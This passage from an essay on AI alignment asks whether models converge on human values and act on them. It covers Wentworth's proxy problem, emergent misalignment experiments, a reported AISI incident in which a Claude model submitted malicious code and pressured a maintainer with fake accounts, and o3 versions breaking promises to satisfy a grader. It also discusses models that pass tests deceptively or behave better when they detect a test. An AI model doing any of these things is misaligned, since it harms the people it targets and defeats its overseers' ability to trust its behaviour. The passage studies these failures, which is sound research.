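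davidad's wider theory makes agreement with humans less certain still. In the conversation with Vals, he traces goodness to minds in separate universes that cannot communicate, but choose which other worlds to simulate. He thinks there is an obvious policy for all of them to choose, a Schelling point that benefits everyone and brings diverse information together. One reader of Vals and davidad calls the theory a promissory note, and asks whether such a coalition would even be compatible with human flourishing in the near future.

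davidad expects independent minds to agree on compassion and non-coercion, but not on one person, one vote. He thinks human values, fully thought through, would no longer be recognisably human, and would oppose keeping most of the reachable universe under human control. Many people who hope for convergence on human values would not consider that outcome a success. If he is right about the models, the ambitious reading of premise 3 is true of goodness but may be false of much that humans now value.

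### When a system relies on its idea of good

The distinction between natural and convergent abstractions matters most for cases outside the training data. Suppose Ben is recovering from an operation, and a robot has to decide how many hours a week, h, to help him with things he could do for himself. Some help is welcome, but too much takes away his independence. Let the value people would place on h hours be

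V(h) = h − h²/20

The robot has seen only cases with between 0 and 4 hours of help, and has learned the simpler rule S(h) = 0.8h. In that range, its scores never differ from the value to people by more than 0.2, and both rank every option in the same order. If the robot chooses within that range, it gives 4 hours, as people would. If it can choose anything up to 40 hours and maximizes its own score, it gives 40, which scores 32 but has a value to people of 40 − 80 = −40. People would have chosen 10 hours, with a value of 5.

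If goodness is a natural abstraction, the world contains something that can correct the robot. Independence is part of what makes Ben's life go well, and any learner that keeps investigating should find the point at which help becomes harmful. If goodness is only a convergent abstraction, people and the robot agree because they faced similar cases. Further learning might teach the robot how people react to 40 hours of help, but there would be no fact beyond human attitudes to pull the two concepts together where people have no settled view. The hypotheses therefore differ in what they predict:

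| Situation | If goodness is natural | If it is only convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | Humans and models mostly agree | Humans and models mostly agree |
| New cases, such as what we owe to a copied mind | Learners with different histories move towards the same answer | Answers depend on each learner's history |
| Hard optimisation of a model's idea of good | Errors shrink as the model understands more | The optimiser finds and exploits the differences |

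The first row is why we can't use good behaviour in ordinary conversations to tell them apart. Even if goodness is a natural abstraction, that alone doesn't make hard optimisation safe, because a system may act on its idea of good before it understands goodness well enough. davidad himself distinguishes learning the abstraction from acting on it reliably, even under attack.

A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests a third possibility, that models learn ideas of good from several schools of thought and present the dominant one as the truth. The reader reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes answered political questions differently depending on the language used, and moralised more about drug use when asked in Russian. A model that had settled on one idea of good should give the same moral verdict in every language, provided translators have checked that the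 question means the same thing in each.

Consistency within one model would not show that its idea of good is natural, since training could have made a local view consistent. A harder test would extend Ramidi and Scharp's proposal to compare models trained on texts from different cultures, using only texts from before those cultures had much contact. Researchers would ask the models about cases that none of the texts discuss, let each model reflect at length and revise its answers without seeing the others', and measure whether the answers moved closer together. All the texts would still be human, so even a positive result would not show whether the insects would reach the same view.

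## From having a value concept to acting on it

Anthropologists from an intelligent hive could learn exactly what humans value without wanting to give us any of it. The same could be true of an AI system, whether it got its concept of human values from human text or from the structure of the world. Premise 4 of the argument from convergence is that a system with the concept will act on it, or that people can easily make it do so.

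### The same representation, opposite goals

Similar representations do not imply similar motivation. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each run a driverless taxi, and each has promised Ben a lift to the airport. They represent every outcome x by the same pair of numbers, f(x). The first number is 1 if the system keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. The second measures, from 0 to 1, how easily Ben reaches his flight. A scores an outcome by the inner product w·f(x), with weights w = (1, 2), and B scores it by −w·f(x). Each system brings about the outcome it scores highest.

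| Outcome | f(x) | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Ben to the airport | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Send another taxi | (0, 0.8) | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Leave Ben waiting | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A drives Ben and B leaves him waiting, but their vectors are identical, so they share every neighbour and their CKA is 1. Applying these measures to the scores would not reveal the difference either. If A gives two outcomes the scores s and t, B gives them −s and −t, so the product of the two scores and the distance between them are the same in both systems. No measure built from inner products or distances can detect that the two systems rank outcomes in opposite order.

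Smaller differences in motivation can be harder to notice because they may not affect ordinary behaviour. A third system with the same representation and the weights (0, 2) gives no weight to promises. It scores the outcomes 2, 1.6 and 0, so it ranks them as A does and also drives Ben. But it would send another taxi if the burden of driving subtracted more than 0.4 points, while A would keep its promise for any burden below 1.4 points.

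Armstrong and Mindermann showed that opposite goals can explain the same behaviour. The problem here is different, because two systems that represent the world in the same way can act in opposite ways. To find out what a system is aiming for, researchers have to study how its representations affect its choices, for example by changing them and observing what it does.

### Belief, desire and intelligence

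The philosopher David Hume separated belief from desire in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Ann believes a certain road leads to the airport, but she takes it only because she wants something, such as for Ben to catch his flight. Hume concluded that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and that no ultimate desire conflicts with reason. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger."

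Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about AI in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. A system could therefore be far better than people at all of these and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. The thesis is about which systems are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build.

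Motivational internalists disagree with Hume about moral beliefs, holding that a sincere moral judgement necessarily motivates the person who makes it, at least a little. Suppose an argument convinces Ann, who has always voted for one party, that she ought to vote for the other. We expect her to become somewhat inclined to do so, and if she doesn't, we doubt that she was convinced. Externalists reply that people can know what is right and have no motivation to do it, for instance when they are severely depressed. Michael Smith defends a weaker version of internalism, in which a moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are rational.

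Internalism supports premise 4 less than it seems to. If internalism is true, a system that predicts human moral verdicts perfectly but isn't motivated by them has not made any moral judgements. The philosopher R. M. Hare said that people who use "good" without being motivated by it are using the word in inverted commas, to mean "what others call good". The first three premises show at most that a system has this kind of concept. To show that the system also makes moral judgements, an internalist would first have to show that they motivate it, which is what premise 4 was supposed to establish.

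Bostrom argues that his thesis would hold even if internalism were true, because a system could be excellent at planning without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it.

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models on practical grounds. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible versions, so no system can evaluate them all. A system needs values to determine what is relevant, and language models absorb these from human text. Heylighen also argues that language models have no drive of their own, because their goals come from users' prompts. He concludes that the real challenge is to make them apply the ethical values they have learned.

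The point about relevance is sound, but knowing what matters to people is as useful for swindling them as for helping them. The claim about prompts fits a chatbot better than a model that developers have trained to complete long tasks. Such training rewards some outcomes over others, so it can give a model tendencies that no user asked for.

### Pointing training at an existing concept

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth hopes that training can draw on a value concept the system already has. This hope does not depend on internalism. Developers must still get the system to aim at that concept instead of some other part of its model of the world, a difficulty known as the pointing problem.

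In 2020, Wentworth estimated the chance of the whole path at about 10%. *Simulators Increase the Likelihood of Alignment by Default* later raised this to around 30% because of progress in AI. Both figures are personal judgements, not results of a calculation.

Wentworth worries that during training the system may learn to predict the rating process instead of using its value concept, which is known as the proxy problem. A simplified calculation shows how more data can cause this.

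Suppose raters approve of whatever looks good to them, except for random slips in 10% of cases. What looks good differs from what is good in 2% of cases. A learner compares two explanations of the ratings: that raters reward what is good, and that they reward what looks good. It starts by favouring the first by a million to one because it already has a simple concept of the good. Each time the explanations predict different ratings and the rater follows appearances, the odds shift towards the second by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

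After 100 ratings, the explanations will have disagreed in about two cases, and the first will still be ahead by about 12,000 to 1 (10⁶/9²). After 1,000 ratings, they will have disagreed in about 20 cases. If raters followed appearances in 18 of these and not in the other two, the second explanation will be ahead by nearly two billion to one (9¹⁶/10⁶). Collecting more feedback of the same quality will have made the learner worse at what the developers wanted.

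The learner might not start with this advantage. One commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that a system that predicts people well will also have concepts of what various groups say about values. Ratings are things people say, so these concepts may fit the ratings better from the start than the concept of human values does. Another commenter adds that many things occur together in the training data, such as human wellbeing, smiles, money and presses of a reward button. A system that learned to pursue them all together could behave well in training and later pursue only smiles.

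Wentworth expected deception to be the most likely way for the plan to fail. This could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, because developers try out different training objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what they want, which selects for appearing to do it. If the plan did work, Wentworth considered the outcome close to a best case, because a system that pursued a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without errors growing from one to the next. But people could not be certain that the plan had worked.

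The discussion below the essay also distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the developers train for X and the system ends up pursuing a rough approximation of X. Wentworth argues that this is less likely if X is a natural abstraction, because the system will probably have learned X itself. A critic replies that this doesn't prevent the second kind, in which a system learns X perfectly, pursues something else, and uses its knowledge of X to show the developers what they want to see while they are watching. An accurate value concept would make such a system better at passing tests.

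### Too many concepts to choose from

Critics of the convergence argument usually doubt that human values are a natural abstraction, but another objection is that there may be too many such abstractions. People describe one another in many ways, and several of the resulting concepts could be called "human values". These might include what a person chooses, what they enjoy, what they say they believe in, and what they would want after long reflection. If one of these concepts is natural, the others may well be too, and there could be a continuous range of concepts between them.

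In that case, the structure of the world narrows the options but doesn't single out the right one. Developers would have to choose examples that separate concepts that usually coincide. A case in which Ann enjoys gambling, wishes she didn't, and gambles anyway would be more informative than many cases in which she wants lunch and eats it.

One reply is that some abstractions are more natural than others, in that more kinds of learner can learn them easily or represent them simply. Training might then tend to select the most natural of the candidate value concepts. This would make the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. The most natural concept could be something like what people choose, while we would want a powerful system to pursue something closer to what people would endorse on reflection.

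Another proposal is to aim at something less ambitious than human values. A system could carry out one technical task, avoid side effects that people would find strange or harmful, and then shut down. It would need a good concept of a side effect but not a complete theory of the good. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks a system could be safe simply by reliably refusing to seize power. Training still has to be able to reach these concepts, and the proxy problem applies to them too, since a rater may not notice a side effect.

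Making the target more abstract does not avoid the choice either. Someone who loves pizza and hates seafood can agree with someone of the opposite taste that people should have tasty food, but a cook making one dish for both still needs to know what each finds tasty. Similarly, everyone may agree that an AI system should promote human flourishing, but this gives the system no guidance until someone specifies which states of the world count as flourishing.

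### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, give some idea of how easily developers can redirect a model. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to prompts unrelated to code, even ones as ordinary as "I am bored." The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice.

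One explanation is that the model has a general representation of good and bad behaviour, and that narrow training shifts the model along it. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions associated with misalignment in separately fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misaligned behaviour in another. They later found that learning to be bad in general is more efficient and stable for a model than learning to be bad in one narrow area (summarised in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*).

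Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined whether such models also use the same internal parts. They fine-tuned three copies of a small chat model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on recommendations for extreme sports. On 168 questions from other areas, the copies gave misaligned answers about 27 to 35% of the time.

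For each copy, they subtracted the average internal vector for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones, which gave a direction associated with misalignment. They then transplanted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and measured how far this turned the original's vectors towards the misaligned direction. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five on this measure in all three copies.

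Finally, they replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output while the copy answered nine questions, 16 times each. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
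| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the heads' outputs from one copy into another and measured how strongly the receiving copy preferred misaligned answers. On average, the transplants restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving copy's own heads.

These results fit the idea of a general good-or-bad feature, at least within one model. They do not show that separately developed models would share such a feature, because all three copies started from the same network. There were also few questions, and the medical copy wrote all the answers used to find the directions, so some of the overlap may reflect that copy's style.

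*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that the model forgets some of its safety training rather than adopting a bad character. It suggests that safety training creates or strengthens internal directions that support good behaviour in many areas at once, so fine-tuning in one area can weaken these directions everywhere.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report a result that is easier to explain this way. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too, although nothing in them was meant to be harmful. Across questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.3, with those of the model before any safety training. Both explanations may be partly right, since answer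 quality also mattered.

If there is a general feature, training on good examples should affect behaviour as widely as training on bad ones. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health, science and education, rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. These models did better than models given the same amount of other training on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks of good behaviour. The gains extended beyond the fields used in training and persisted when testers tried to provoke bad behaviour.

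This is good evidence for the weaker version of premise 4, that people can make a system act on a value concept it already has. The same experiments show that the connection is easy to alter. A few thousand examples can make a model behave well in general, but a few thousand others can undo that, even when the people who chose them did not intend this. A high benchmark score also does not show why a model behaves well. The model might do so only because it predicts that good behaviour will score highly.

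### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful.

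The model therefore had a value concept that people could consult, much as Barnett described, and consulting it produced the right answer, but the concept did not reliably guide the model's actions. Earlier comparisons between models' stated values and the values behind their advice found a similar gap, but in this case the action could have hurt someone.

The gap may arise because a question about harm activates the model's concept of harm, while a long technical task does not. The concept may also be active during the task but affect the model's actions less than the goal of finishing the task does. Or the model may not have believed that the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so part of their improvement may come from recognising tests.

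These explanations call for different remedies. If the concept is inactive, reminding the model of the possible harm might be enough. If the concept is active but outweighed, developers would have to change the model's goals. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the model's representation of harm is active while it attacks, and whether strengthening that representation stops the attack.

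### Convergence on seeking reward

Developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually automated) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

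Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these two kinds of model apart. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about what different parties want. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour followed what each believed about the grader. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in a prompt, or take it as a sign of a test.

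They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
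|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it expected honesty to score well, so its behaviour would look excellent if tested only under that condition. This experiment is close to a direct test of the strongest conclusion people draw from convergence, that a system will keep its promise to Ben even if it would gain by breaking it. The late version represented the promise well enough to discuss the conflict in its reasoning, but it usually still did what it expected the grader to reward.

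The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the versions differed much less. So training had not simply made the model more responsive to documents about what people want.

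Training the model to cheat strengthened the effect. When Højmark and colleagues applied the method to the open model gpt-oss-120b, it shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points. The average was 86 points for versions trained to cheat on tests of their code.

Varied training might favour this motivation for much the same reason it favours shared representations. Huh and colleagues argue that the more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer representations will work for all of them. The same is true of motivations, and the tasks in a broad training programme may have little in common except that a grader scores them all.

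Suppose a model succeeds 10,000 times during training. If the successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, training has about 1,000 chances to reinforce a habit that suits only one kind. With 1,000 kinds, it has about ten. Working out what the grader will reward helps with every kind of task, so training has up to 10,000 chances to reinforce that habit in both cases.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough. When the initial frequency of this reasoning and the variety of tasks are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't. So if the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly fixed factor makes up for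 it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a more general mathematical account of which traits spread during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. It also predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Usefulness across many tasks cannot fully explain reward-seeking, because arithmetic is also useful in many tasks and is not a form of reward-seeking. Trying to do what the developers intend also applies to every task, and a model that has learned from human text has the concepts it needs for this. The two motivations lead to different scores when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards something other than what the developers intended in 3% of attempts, a perfect reward-seeker scores 100% and a perfectly obedient model scores 97%.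 Adding more tasks with equally imperfect graders does not remove the reward-seeker's advantage.

Better graders would narrow the gap, but even a perfect grader would only make the two motivations score equally well. Training would then not select against reward-seeking in a model that already had it. Such a model might behave well as long as it believed it was being scored, and nobody could infer from that good behavior how it would behave otherwise.

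A model might also seek reward as a means to something else, such as preventing its developers from changing its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect this less often. A model with such a hidden goal has to keep checking whether pleasing the grader still serves that goal. If it always does during training, the check never changes the model's behaviour, and training may remove the check. The model would then try to do whatever training favours.

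It is unclear how general this tendency is. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they differ from the models OpenAI releases. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The result shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce a reward-seeker, but Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell which difference protects a model from becoming one.
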